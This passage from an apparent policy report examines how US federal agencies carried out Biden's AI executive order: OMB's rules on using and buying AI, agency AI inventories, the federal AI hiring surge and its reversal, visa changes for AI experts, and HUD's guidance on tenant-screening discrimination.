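7. Train the investigators, decide which actions need human approval, monitor the results, and repeat the tests at least once a year.
8. Describe the system in plain language in the inventory, tell people when its use led to a decision against them, and give them a way to ask a human to reconsider.

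The third step matters because performance depends on how the agency uses the software. If the software wrongly matches one in a million photos of strangers, a search of 10 million photos would produce about ten wrong candidates, whether or not the right person is in the collection. A supplier's test on a small collection might produce none.

The last step has large exceptions for police work. The department could delay telling a suspect about the match until shortly before trial, and it did not have to let people opt out of AI used solely for a criminal investigation. By contrast, a federal agency that used AI to deny a benefit would have had to tell the applicant and, where practicable, offer a human alternative. State-run benefits came under separate guidance. The exceptions for police are understandable, since guilty suspects would opt out, but they leave suspects more dependent on checks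 inside the agency that suspects cannot see.

### Extensions and waivers

An agency that could not meet the December deadline could keep using a system if OMB granted a one-time extension of up to one year. Its Chief AI Officer could instead waive a particular practice after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The officer had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency had to publish a summary where the law allowed.

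The main weakness of the rules was that agencies judged their own compliance. The "independent" reviewer could work for the same agency, and the official who granted waivers was also responsible for promoting AI. OMB could ask for an agency's records, but M-24-10 did not provide for routine outside audits. This may be unavoidable in a government with thousands of AI uses, but it made the public inventories an important check.

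### The rules for buying AI

Agencies often depend on a supplier's cooperation to test software they have bought. OMB addressed this in M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024). The memorandum is dated 24 September 2024, and the administration released it on 3 October with a fact sheet, *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (White House, 2024).

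M-24-18 did not cover common commercial products that merely contain AI, such as a word processor that corrects spelling. It would probably cover a word processor bought mainly for its AI features.

Every contract had to make clear who owned the data, the models and anything made from them. OMB also advised agencies to permanently prohibit suppliers from using government data, or the results of processing it, to train commercial AI without consent. Otherwise a supplier could use one agency's records to improve a product it sells to other customers.

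OMB was also concerned about "vendor lock-in", in which an agency stays with a supplier because leaving would be too expensive or difficult. Where practicable, contracts had to require suppliers to train agency staff, hand over data and models in a reusable form, and provide cloud services without charging fees for moving data to a competitor.

For AI that affected rights or safety, contracts had to let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly. Agencies had to test with data they chose themselves and, if possible, keep that data from the supplier so that the supplier could not tune its product to the test. Contracts could not stop an agency from disclosing its test results. Where feasible, suppliers also had to report serious failures within 72 hours, or within another period suited to the severity of the failure.

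Young added special terms for some products. She advised agencies buying face recognition to require a list of possible matches with similarity scores, detailed logs, and testing by NIST where practicable. Suppliers of general-purpose generative AI for wide use in an agency had to make realistic images, audio and video identifiable as AI-generated, for example with watermarks or signed metadata. This requirement was the closest OMB came to the labelling instructions that section 4.5 of the order asked for. But it covered only what the AI tools produced, so it would not have helped the public recognise an agency's genuine videos.

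Agencies had to request any extension under M-24-10 before 15 October, less than two weeks after M-24-18 became public. But they had until 1 November to identify their contracts for rights- and safety-impacting AI, and until 1 December to make them comply. An agency that discovered a difficult contract in late October was therefore too late to ask for more time and would have to renegotiate within weeks, find grounds for a waiver or stop using the system.

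The rules applied to other AI contracts if they came from invitations to bid issued on or after 23 March 2025, or were renewed after that date. OMB replaced the memorandum 11 days later. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies could have trouble following AI guidance on top of the government's ordinary purchasing rules, particularly when deciding at what stage to assess risks.

### How agencies started

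Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) used public information up to 20 October 2024 to check 266 agencies for the officers, plans and budget requests. It found that 19 of the 24 major departments and agencies posted their compliance plans on time, and the other five did so within weeks. Of 11 other large agencies, three met the deadline and three more were a few weeks late.

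In total, 30 of these 35 agencies (86%) had filed either a plan or a statement that they did not use AI. That is far better than the 12% that had published the plans Trump required in 2019 on their powers to regulate AI, though those plans may have been harder to write.

The rate was much lower among small agencies. Only 55 of all 266 agencies, about a fifth, had published a plan or statement. Many of the rest may use little or no AI, but M-24-10 required them to say so publicly.

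Eighty agencies had publicly named a Chief AI Officer. Agencies had to identify the officer only to OMB, so this count does not measure compliance. Of the 80 officers, 89% already held another post, such as Chief Information Officer, and only one came from outside government. A senior technology official already knows the agency's systems and has some authority over them, but an officer with two jobs has less time to review risky uses.

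Money was also short. Stanford HAI found that 65% of agencies had not asked Congress for specific AI funding for the 2025 financial year. The rest requested an average of $270,000 for the Chief AI Officer's office, which might pay for one or two senior staff. The Defense Department was a major exception, requesting $435 million for its Chief Digital and AI Officer. Some requests may have been low because the administration sent Congress its 2025 budget a few weeks before OMB issued M-24-10.

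The plans also varied in quality. Of the 42 agencies that filed plans, 37 mentioned an internal body to govern AI and 25 said they were developing guidance on generative AI. But only 14 specified safeguards and oversight for generative AI, and nine explained how these worked.

### What the inventories can and cannot show

The number of AI uses that agencies listed grew quickly. The table combines figures from Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* and Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

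| Inventory year | Uses listed | Uses marked as needing safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | Not yet required |
| 2024 | 2,133 | 351 (16.5%) |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 445 (12.3%) |

Most reports put growth in 2025 at about 70%. Global Government Forum gives 105% because it compares the 2025 total with a lower 2024 figure of 1,757, which probably comes from an earlier, less complete version of the list.

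It is unclear how many of the 351 uses met the minimum practices by 1 December 2024 and how many relied on an extension or waiver. Agencies had to publish their waivers individually, but M-24-10 did not require a government-wide total.

GAO's December 2023 audit also found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 inventories. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) later reported that the total number of AI uses at 11 agencies nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024.

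Some of the growth comes from better reporting. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, which accounts for more than a quarter of the government-wide increase that year. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA had begun to include research and development projects, and a spokesperson said the agency's actual use of AI had not changed much.

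Agencies also disagree about what to count. Brookings found that some listed ordinary statistical programming languages as AI uses, sometimes more than once, while others left them out. The total of 3,611 entries is therefore a poor measure of how much AI the government uses. The entries are more useful for checking whether a particular agency uses AI for a particular purpose.

The lists also show why the purchasing rules mattered. Agencies developed about half of the uses in the 2024 inventory in-house, according to the CIO Council's *AI in Action*. But Brookings found that contractors had helped build 72% of the systems in full operation in 2025 for which agencies reported an origin.

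### What changed in April 2025

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that revoking Biden's order did not cancel either memorandum. OMB replaced both on 3 April 2025. In the White House (2025) announcement of the change, federal technology chief Greg Barbaccia blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

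Young's successor, Russell Vought, issued the new rules on use in M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The table compares them with those in M-24-10.

| Provision of M-24-10 | Result | In M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI Officers | Kept | More emphasis on speeding up adoption |
| Governance boards | Kept | No minimum number of meetings |
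| Compliance plans and inventories | Kept | Much the same |
| Rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses | Merged | One "high-impact" category |
| Impact assessment | Kept | Adds costs and the signature of whoever accepts the risk |
| Independent evaluation | Merged | Part of the impact assessment |
| Yearly review with new tests | Loosened | "Periodic" human review, where feasible |
| Tests for differences between demographic groups | Dropped as a separate practice | Assessment covers data on protected groups and plans to prevent unlawful discrimination |
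| Consultation with affected communities | Loosened | A way for users and the public to send feedback, where appropriate |
| Notice to people harmed by a decision | Dropped | None required |
| Option to choose a human instead | Dropped | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Human review and appeal | Kept | When appropriate |
| One-year extensions | Dropped | New deadline of 3 April 2026 for all uses |
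| Waivers | Kept | Much the same |

Vought also exempted pilot projects from the minimum practices if they were small, short and approved by the Chief AI Officer. Young had encouraged pilots as a final stage of testing but had not exempted them. The exemption makes it easier for agencies to try out AI, though a small pilot can still harm the people in it.

Dropping the notice requirement may weaken the right to appeal. People can still appeal a decision made with AI, but agencies no longer have to tell them that AI was involved, so they may not know to argue that the software made a mistake.

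Both memoranda define risky AI by whether its output is "a principal basis" for a decision, but M-25-21 changed when AI is presumed to be risky. Under M-24-10, significant influence on a listed activity was enough to trigger the presumption, and only the Chief AI Officer could overrule it. Under M-25-21, the presumption applies only if the AI is already a principal basis for the decision. Another official can overrule it by notifying the Chief AI Officer in writing, and OMB receives the explanation on request. Brookings describes the test itself as having moved from whether AI "significantly influenced" an outcome to whether it was the "principal basis" for one, but only the presumption changed in this way.

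It is unclear whether the old safeguards were a major cause of slow adoption. They applied to only about one in six of the uses listed in 2024. They may have discouraged some agencies from proposing riskier projects, but Brookings also identified shortages of skilled staff and funding, slow security approvals and a cautious culture, which the new memoranda could only partly address.

The purchasing rules moved to M-25-22, which still protects government data and guards against vendor lock-in. Its terms for risky AI now apply to the single high-impact category. According to the National Law Review, the memo is also part of a policy of strongly preferring American-made AI. In M-25-21, Vought kept Young's general advice on data and competition but left out her recommendations on buying face recognition, generative AI and energy-efficient systems.

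### Compliance in 2026

OMB told agencies to publish their latest inventories by 2 December 2025, then moved the deadline to 28 January 2026 because of a 43-day government shutdown, according to FedScoop. Some agencies missed the new deadline, including the Environmental Protection Agency, which first published its inventory on 10 February, according to its website. OMB released the combined inventory on 14 April.

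According to Brookings, more than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation lacked some of the required risk information, such as whether the agency had tested the system or offered appeals. A blank entry does not prove that an agency skipped a test, and agencies prepared much of this information before the 3 April 2026 deadline to follow the minimum practices or stop using the system. But because of the gaps, outsiders cannot check whether agencies complied, and some entries described safeguards as in progress for systems already in operation.

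Around the April deadline, some agencies added details about safeguards to their inventories, while others removed the high-impact label, FedScoop reported. Removing the label can be a legitimate correction, but it also frees the agency from the minimum practices.

The classification of AI uses was fairly stable between the 2024 and 2025 lists. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two. Of those that agencies had marked in 2024 as affecting rights or safety, 175 were labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. Eight other uses gained the label. The 32 included some of the uses most likely to worry the public, such as nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. One of the nine is software that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to deal with first.

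Agencies usually justified removing the label by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. They gave the same reason for many of the 110 uses in a new category, "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". This use of the category is strange because, under M-25-21, a system that is not a principal basis for a decision should not be presumed high-impact.

Two parts of Homeland Security applied the test in opposite ways. Immigration and Customs Enforcement put uses in the new category when the AI's output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection labelled such uses high-impact, while noting that staff did not rely on the output alone.

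Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would be clearer, but it would cover many minor uses, such as software that sorts applications by date or topic before a person reads them. Agencies would need lighter checks for those uses.

The Department of Veterans Affairs has more high-impact uses of AI than any other agency, many of them in health care. Friedler said that the department's 2025 list gave less detail than its 2024 list about how it protected veterans, though it may be taking the same precautions without describing them.

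## Did the order bring AI specialists into the government and the country?

Civilian agencies hired about 250 people in the order's first year, though not all of them were AI specialists in the usual sense, and many left within months of Trump taking office. The effect on immigration is harder to detect. Agencies clarified several visa rules and briefly tried an easier way to renew visas, but only Congress can raise the limits on most work visas and green cards. The Labor Department also asked whether employers should have to prove a shortage of American workers in AI jobs, but never proposed a rule.

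### The hiring tools

Biden created an AI and Technology Talent Task Force, run by White House offices, to coordinate a "talent surge", but set no target for the number of hires. He also told the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, to look for ways to speed up hiring.

The most useful tool was probably direct-hire authority. Agencies normally have to rate and rank applicants before choosing one, but this authority lets them advertise a job and hire any qualified person. According to GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024), OPM approved it on 29 December 2023 for mid-level and senior AI jobs such as computer scientist, IT specialist and program analyst. The authority lasts until the end of 2028 unless OPM ends it sooner.

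OPM also allowed "excepted" appointments, which are made outside the usual competitive hiring system. Agencies could use them for up to four years to hire temporary staff to carry out the order, and could change the standard qualifications.

In pooled hiring, several agencies share one job advertisement and one list of approved candidates. OPM tried this for data scientists in January 2024, after ten experts from nine agencies met to discuss the skills they needed. Candidates who agreed to share their applications could receive offers from other agencies without applying again.

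Pay was a harder problem. OPM's guidance of February 2024 explained how agencies could use existing bonuses, student loan repayments and flexible working, but provided no new money. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) acknowledged that the government could not match private salaries for technical jobs.

Agencies used the faster hiring methods. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force found that, in the first months, about 30% of advertisements for AI-related jobs relied on direct-hire authority. Brookings later found that nearly 33% of AI job listings used some form of expedited hiring, compared with 17% of other technical listings.

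The surge also relied on four programmes that recruit technologists in groups:

- The Presidential Innovation Fellows place experienced people in agencies as advisers for a year.
- The US Digital Corps gives people early in their careers a two-year fellowship that is meant to end in a permanent federal job.
- The US Digital Service, then part of the White House, sent senior technologists to fix important public services.
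- The DHS AI Corps was new, with 50 planned positions.

The AI Corps alone received more than 14,000 applications, or about 280 for each position, according to FedScoop's *Secret Service begins recruiting for AI working group*.

### How many people joined

The published totals are easy to misread because they come from different dates and count different things.

| Date | Figure | What it covers |
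|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | About 2,300 applications | Sent through the government's AI jobs page to four technology programmes |
| 31 March 2024 | Over 172 hires | Over 150 hired directly by agencies and 22 through the technology programmes |
| September 2024 | Over 150 hires | Published by GAO that month, but apparently the agencies' total from March |
| October 2024 | Over 250 hires | Everyone hired through the surge, including over 30 in the DHS AI Corps |

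Most of the growth in hiring between March and October was already planned in the spring. The Digital Corps expected 52 AI-related fellows by the end of August, the Innovation Fellows another 13 and the Digital Service another seven. Adding these 72 to the 172 already hired gives 244. If the September figure is read as a new count, hiring wrongly appears to stall over the summer and then jump by 100 in a month.

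DHS announced the first ten members of its AI Corps in June 2024, so its 30 or more hires were probably in addition to the 244. That would make the total about 274, which fits the White House figure of "over 250" but allows for few hires by other agencies over those six months. Either the programmes missed their targets or other agencies hired very few people, and the figures are too vague to tell which.

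The direct hiring numbers also came from the agencies themselves. The early hiring requirements that GAO audited were for plans, reviews and guidance, so an agency could meet them without hiring anyone.

### Who counted as an AI hire

The surge covered "AI and AI-enabling" roles, which OMB defined as jobs whose main duties are "important for successful and responsible AI outcomes". It included economists, sociologists, product managers, privacy lawyers, civil rights specialists and technical recruiters, as well as people who build and test models.

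A broad definition makes sense for this purpose. An agency that wants to use AI to process benefit claims needs an engineer, someone who can judge whether the software is legal, and someone who can manage its introduction. But because the definition is broad, the total is a poor measure of how many people could examine a model's code or design a test for it.

The only published breakdown covers the two fellowship programmes, which expected to hire 86 AI-related fellows in 2024. They classed 35 as AI-specific and 51 as AI-enabling. If the same split applied to all 250 hires, about 100 would have been AI specialists in the narrow sense. This is a rough guess, because the fellowships may have recruited a different mix from other agencies. In October the White House called all 250 "AI practitioners", without distinguishing between the two groups.

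Some of the new staff helped write the government's policy on its own use of AI. Others worked to shorten waits at the Social Security Administration, simplify tax filing and help veterans track their medical care, according to *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett, 2025). The DHS team helped build a generative AI tool for the whole department.

### Was it enough?

The surge brought in far fewer people than agencies said they needed. In April 2024, agencies planned to hire more than 500 additional people by September 2025 and reported a current need for over 350 more. The task force did not make clear whether the 350 were on top of the 500. If they were, agencies needed at least 850 people, and the hires between April and October met perhaps a tenth of that need.

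These figures also leave out the Defense Department, which planned to hire over 2,500 people in AI-related roles by the end of fiscal year 2024 and over 9,000 by the end of fiscal year 2025. Its plans were so much larger that it may have been counting different kinds of jobs.

The task force surveyed 161 employees at 36 agencies, and about half said they lacked the data, software or computing power to build, test or audit AI. The sample was small and may not have been representative, but the result suggests that more staff would not have solved every problem, because some new experts would have lacked the tools to do their jobs.

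Much of the hiring plan depended on Congress rather than on the order. Biden asked Congress for money to continue the effort, including $20 million for technical staff at the Digital Service and $8 million for AI hiring on digital teams at 11 agencies. The task force also wanted Congress to lift a cap on the fund that supports the two fellowship programmes and to allow higher pay for people with scarce skills.

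Job advertisements are a useful check because they do not depend on what agencies chose to count as part of the surge. Brookings found that federal listings mentioning AI skills rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, when they made up about 8% of technical listings. Some of that growth would probably have happened without the order, because ChatGPT's release in late 2022 set off excitement about AI.

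### How many stayed

Trump froze most civilian hiring on 20 January 2025, the day he revoked the order. He also renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service, after the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting initiative led by Elon Musk. Within weeks the administration began dismissing many recent hires. It then closed 18F, according to Accounting Today's *Trump shutters Obama-era tech office*. 18F was a technology office in the General Services Administration (GSA) that had grown out of the Innovation Fellows.

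People hired in the surge were unusually vulnerable to dismissal. New federal employees serve a probationary period, usually a year or two, during which an agency can dismiss them more easily. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) notes that many recent AI hires were still on probation in February 2025. Others had temporary appointments. Direct-hire authority had helped agencies recruit people quickly, but it didn't protect them from dismissal.

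Nobody seems to have published a count of how many left. The best-known figure comes from Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who told Bennett that she had helped hire about 250 AI experts in less than a year. She estimated that about 10% were still in government, which would be about 25 people. Several other former officials said the administration had quickly pushed out most of the new hires.

Quirarte knew the group well, but she had resigned 23 days into the new administration and was giving an estimate in April 2025. Later evidence from the Digital Corps suggests that her estimate was too low, at least if it was meant to cover everyone in the surge. In *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* (Kuang, 2026), the programme's director reports that 71 fellows graduated in the summer of 2026 and that 87% of them, or about 62, were staying in full-time government jobs.

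The fellowship lasts two years, so most of these graduates must have started in 2024, when the Digital Corps planned to hire 80 people, 52 of them in AI-related roles. If it hired exactly 80 and all 71 graduates came from that group, at most nine dropped out. Even if all nine had AI-related roles, 43 AI-related fellows finished. That is 17% of 250, without counting anyone from the other programmes or agencies. This is only a rough check because the actual class may have been larger or smaller than planned, but it suggests that retention varied greatly between programmes.

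Other groups reportedly shrank or disbanded. The February 2025 dismissals included Innovation Fellows, according to WIRED reporting cited in FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows*. The DHS AI Corps has reportedly disbanded, with its remaining members reassigned, though the department did not answer FedScoop's questions about it. Lawfare warned in February 2025 that plans to dismiss 497 probationary staff at NIST threatened the surge. Those staff worked in many fields, so the figure is weak evidence of how many AI experts NIST would lose.

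About 317,000 federal employees were expected to be out of the government by the end of 2025, and far more had retired or resigned than had been dismissed, according to OPB's *Under Trump, 317,000 workers are out of the government* (2025). AI specialists could find better-paid work more easily than most, so some would probably have left even if their jobs had been safe. In April 2026, Brookings still considered it unclear how much of the new AI talent the government had lost simply because recent hires were easier to remove.

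### What replaced the surge

In April 2025, about two months after the mass dismissals started, the Trump administration's OMB told agencies to recruit similar people, with experience designing and running AI systems. Former officials told Bennett that the earlier cuts had wasted public money and might force agencies to rely more on expensive contractors.

The main successor is the US Tech Force, which OPM announced in a December 2025 memo (Bogardus 2025, *Trump team plans 'US Tech Force'*). It recruits technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two years of government service. Several older hiring routes have also survived. GSA appointed 17 new Innovation Fellows in April 2026, half the number planned for 2024. It also still lists direct hiring as a way to recruit technical staff. The US DOGE Service was also expanding again by April 2026.

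The official who once led the DHS AI Corps is building a team on the same model at the Secret Service, with ten people, a fifth the size of the original. He told FedScoop that a team inside one agency is closer to that agency's work than a group that comes in from headquarters.

Permanent hiring has recovered less. Between the start of 2025 and April 2026, agencies advertised 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise, or about ten a month, according to Brookings. The 2024 average was 26 or 27 a month for all AI-related listings, although the two counts may use slightly different criteria.

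Brookings argues that short-term programmes cannot replace permanent staff, partly because employees who dislike a change can wait for the newcomers to leave. The criticism also applies to Biden's surge, since the Innovation Fellows and the excepted appointments were temporary. The Digital Corps may be a better model, because it is designed to lead to a permanent job and most of its 2026 graduates took one.

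### What the order could change about immigration

Biden also wanted more foreign AI experts to work in the United States. He had much less freedom here than in federal hiring, because Congress sets the main visa categories and the yearly limits on many of them. Agencies could explain the rules, speed up their own procedures and amend regulations, but they could not raise the annual limits on green cards.

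The order's immigration instructions were also often weak. Of the 11 requirements Stanford HAI counted in that section, four only told the Secretary of State to "consider" something, and a fifth did so in part. As of June 2024, Stanford HAI had marked four of the 11 as implemented and two as in progress. It could not verify the other five.

| Measure | What the order asked | What changed by 20 January 2025 | Stanford's status, June 2024 |
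|---|---|---|---|
| Visa appointments and processing | Take appropriate steps | More applicants could skip interviews | In progress |
| Visa renewal inside the country | Consider a programme | A short pilot for H-1B workers | Implemented |
| Renewal for J-1 scholars and science students | Consider a rule | Apparently nothing | Not verifiable |
| Exchange Visitor Skills List (two requirements) | Consider new criteria and an update | New list in December 2024 | Not verifiable |
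| Programme to attract talent overseas | Establish it | Apparently nothing | Not verifiable |
| O-1A, EB-1, EB-2 and startup founders | Make any changes judged necessary | New guidance, mostly after June 2024 | Not verifiable |
| H-1B rules | Continue work on them | Two final rules | Implemented |
| Schedule A | Ask for public comments | No change to the list | Implemented |
| General use of discretion for AI experts | Support and attract them | No single legal change | Implemented |
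| Visa guide and data report | Publish both | No legal change | In progress |

The White House said in March 2024 that the State Department had "evaluated steps for updating" the Skills List. That was all Biden had asked for, but outsiders had nothing they could check.

The tracker is also somewhat inconsistent. Stanford's researchers accepted DHS's statement that it had clarified its policies on O-1A, EB-1 and EB-2 applicants as proof that it had used its discretion to attract AI experts. But they found no verifiable evidence that DHS had met the requirement that named those same categories. They may have wanted proof of a particular new policy, since some of the guidance predated the order.

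### Guidance for people with exceptional skills

The O-1A is a temporary visa, with no annual limit, for people with extraordinary ability in fields such as science and business. EB-1 and EB-2 are categories of green card, which gives the holder permanent residence. EB-1 covers outstanding researchers and people with extraordinary ability, among others, and EB-2 covers people with advanced degrees or exceptional ability. An EB-2 applicant doesn't need an employer's sponsorship if they show that their work is in the national interest.

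US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of DHS that decides these cases, updated its guidance on all three. In October 2024 it confirmed that EB-1 applicants could count team awards, which matters in AI because many people often share the credit for a project. In January 2025 it explained that a company owned by an O-1 applicant could file the petition, which helps founders. A week later it clarified how officers judge national-interest cases, including the requirement that an applicant's exceptional ability relate to their proposed work.

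None of this changed the legal standard. Guidance can make decisions more predictable, encourage qualified people to apply, and help officers refuse weak cases. It could increase numbers most in the O-1A category, because that category has no cap. For EB-1 and EB-2, approving more people can lengthen the queue, especially for applicants born in India and China, who already face long waits because of per-country limits on green cards.

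### The H-1B rules

Congress lets most private employers hire a combined total of 85,000 new H-1B workers a year, so USCIS holds a lottery when they request more. Before 2024, a worker registered by several companies had several chances to win, and some companies were suspected of working together to exploit this.

A rule that DHS published in early 2024 gave each person one chance in the H-1B visa lottery, no matter how many companies registered them. A second rule took effect on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump revoked the order. It clarified which jobs qualify, made it easier for founders to get visas through companies they control, and allowed more nonprofit research organisations to hire outside the visa cap. The last change could help an AI laboratory at a nonprofit whose main mission isn't research.

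As final rules, both outlasted the order, though DHS had proposed them a week before Biden signed it.

### Renewing visas without leaving

An H-1B worker may be allowed to stay in the United States after the visa in their passport expires, but usually needs a new one to return from a trip abroad. Getting it normally requires a visit to a US consulate, and a long wait can leave the worker stuck abroad, away from their job.

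From January to February 2024, the State Department let some H-1B workers renew their visas by post within the United States. The pilot offered up to 20,000 places to people whose earlier visas were issued by consulates in Canada or India during certain periods. It was open to eligible H-1B workers in any field, not only AI. The pilot met the order's requirement to "consider" a programme, but the department did not make it permanent before the change of president. The department also seems not to have proposed extending domestic renewal to J-1 researchers or foreign science students.

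### The Exchange Visitor Skills List

Many foreign researchers come to the United States on J-1 exchange visas. Some must then spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B visa or a green card. This rule is partly meant to return skills to countries that need them, and the State Department keeps a list of those countries and skills.

The department used a list from 2009 until 9 December 2024, when it published a new one based on each country's level of development, size and rate of emigration. The new list dropped more than 30 countries, including India and China, and the change also applied to people who had already come to the United States. Chinese AI researchers who had been subject to the two-year rule only because of the list could now stay and change status, but researchers with certain government funding still had to go home.

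This may have been the most valuable immigration change for AI researchers, since so many of them come from India and China. It came too late to be included in Stanford's tracker.

### Why Schedule A mattered

To sponsor most workers for an EB-2 green card, an employer must first show the Labor Department that it cannot find a qualified American. It has to get an official wage level, advertise the job, consider the applicants and then wait for the department's decision. The process often takes more than a year.

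Schedule A is a short list of occupations in which the department already accepts that there are too few American workers. It covers nurses, physical therapists, and some people of exceptional ability in the sciences or arts. Employers can skip the test for these workers and apply directly to USCIS, so adding AI engineers would have removed one of the slowest steps in the process.

Biden told the Labor Department only to ask the public which occupations were short of workers. It did so in December 2023 and later extended the comment deadline to May 2024. The department would have had to complete a full rulemaking to change its list of shortage occupations before Trump took office eight months later, but it never published a proposal.

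Besides time, another obstacle was probably the lack of an agreed method for deciding when an occupation has a shortage. Employers point to unfilled jobs and long searches. Worker advocates reply that a real shortage should push up wages, and that companies may simply want more candidates at the current salary. Shortages are harder to identify in AI because official job categories do not separate a leading AI researcher from an ordinary programmer.

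Even a finished rule would have had a limited effect on some of the people it was meant to help. Engineers born in India would have joined the green card queue sooner, but the rule would not have shortened the queue.

### Did more AI experts come?

Biden asked DHS for a report on how AI experts had used the immigration system through 30 September 2023, the end of the fiscal year and a month before he signed the order. The report could therefore serve as a baseline, but it could not show whether the order worked.

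The H-1B lottery provides the clearest before-and-after test. USCIS figures show that employers submitted about 759,000 eligible registrations in March 2023, including about 409,000 for people with more than one registration. A year later, under the new rule, they submitted about 470,000, including only 47,000 for people with more than one. But the number of different people registered hardly changed, falling from about 446,000 to 442,000.

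The rule therefore did what DHS intended. The chance that USCIS would select any one registration rose from about 25% to 29%, which gave an engineer with a single job offer slightly better odds. But the cap stayed at 85,000, so the rule changed who got the visas but not how many people did.

The figures for O-1A visas and national-interest green cards are harder to interpret. Petitions had been rising since 2022, when USCIS issued earlier guidance for people in science and technology, so later growth may have had little to do with the order. The approval rate for national-interest cases fell sharply during 2024, but this does not prove the policy failed, because clearer guidance may have encouraged more weak applications.

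None of these figures measures how many AI experts moved to the United States. The petition data have no category for AI, and the same person may appear in several categories. An approved petition does not mean that someone moved, since many applicants already live in the country. Layoffs or higher salaries can also affect applications as much as any government guidance. A better test would compare AI researchers with similar people in fields the order did not favour, but most of the changes applied to both groups.

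### Changes since 2025

The Trump administration has since made several of these routes harder to use. In September 2025 the State Department ended most of the interview waivers it had expanded in December 2023, so H-1B workers once again generally need an interview to renew their visas abroad.

The largest change came on 19 September 2025, when Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition for a worker outside the country. The requirement would expire after 12 months unless extended. USCIS later explained that the payment did not apply to people changing status within the United States. A company could therefore hire a foreign student from an American university without paying it, but would have to pay it to hire the same person from a laboratory in London. Universities had to pay as well, even though their H-1B hires are exempt from the annual cap.

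Several groups sued, including the US Chamber of Commerce, unions and a coalition of states. The Chamber argued that Congress had already set the fees for H-1B visas and that the president could not replace them with his own. The government relied on a law that lets the president restrict the entry of foreigners if he finds that their entry would harm the country. A federal judge in Washington ruled for the government on 23 December 2025, and the Chamber appealed.

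DHS also changed the lottery again, and since early 2026 it has favoured people whose salaries are high for their occupation and area. People at the highest of four wage levels get four entries, while those at the lowest get one entry. This probably helps experienced AI engineers, who are often very well paid, but it hurts new graduates, including those from American AI programmes who are exempt from the $100,000 payment.

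## What did agencies say about discrimination, workers and consumers?

Agencies mostly said that existing law still applies when software makes a decision or helps a person make one. They said this in guidance on housing, hiring, pay and public benefits, and the order required most of that guidance. They also issued a few binding rules, based mainly on earlier laws. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has withdrawn some of the guidance and turned against disparate impact, the legal theory behind much of it.

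### The common approach

In April 2023, six months before the order, the FTC, the CFPB, the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces laws against job discrimination, pledged to apply existing law to automated systems. For example, a landlord who rejects people because of their race breaks the Fair Housing Act, whether a person or a program reads the applications. Five more agencies later joined the pledge, according to the White House. The order required the Justice Department to convene the heads of federal civil rights offices by 28 January 2024, and Stanford HAI confirmed that they met on 10 January.

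Agencies could move quickly because they did not need new powers from Congress. It was harder to explain how laws written decades ago apply to software when the reasons for its outputs may not be visible.

### Tenant screening

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) gave the most detailed explanation in its April 2024 guidance on tenant screening. According to HUD (2024), hundreds of companies sell screening reports to landlords, and the industry earns about $1 billion a year. The companies match an applicant's details against credit files, eviction cases and criminal records. Their reports often include a score or a recommendation to accept or reject the applicant.

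Some companies advertise that they use AI but disclose little about what it does. A company might, for example, use a model to identify which characteristics in data on past tenants are associated with eviction.

The Fair Housing Act forbids intentional discrimination based on race, sex, disability and four other characteristics. It also forbids some practices with a disparate impact, meaning that a neutral rule burdens one group more than another. Suppose a landlord's software rejects everyone with a credit score of 700 or less. A rejected applicant could challenge this in three steps:

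1. The applicant shows that the rule has a discriminatory effect. HUD cited research in which more than half of White households had scores above 700, compared with 21% of Black households. If 100 typical households from each group applied, the software would accept more than 50 White households but only 21 Black ones. National statistics can serve as evidence, though the landlord might reply that local applicants are different.
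2. The landlord has to prove that the rule is necessary for a substantial and legitimate purpose, such as finding tenants who pay their rent. This may be difficult, because credit scores predict whether people will repay loans and generally leave out rent paid on time. HUD knew of no study showing that they predict a successful tenancy.
3. If the landlord succeeds, the applicant can still win by proving that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose. The landlord might, for instance, ignore the scores of applicants whose rent is largely covered by a government voucher.

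Credit scores could still be useful despite the lack of studies, and a landlord with good data could win at the second step. HUD wrote that its criticism would not apply to a new kind of score designed for renters and proven to predict their behavior.

A complex model can make the landlord's case harder, because criteria that nobody can identify are difficult to justify. The model may also learn from poor data. HUD cited a study of more than 3.6 million eviction records, which found that 22% were unclear about the outcome or misrepresented the tenant's history. Fewer than one in five renters are Black, but landlords file more than half of eviction cases against Black renters. Removing race from the data may not help, since a model can reproduce the same pattern from other information, such as postcodes.

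### What landlords and screening companies had to do

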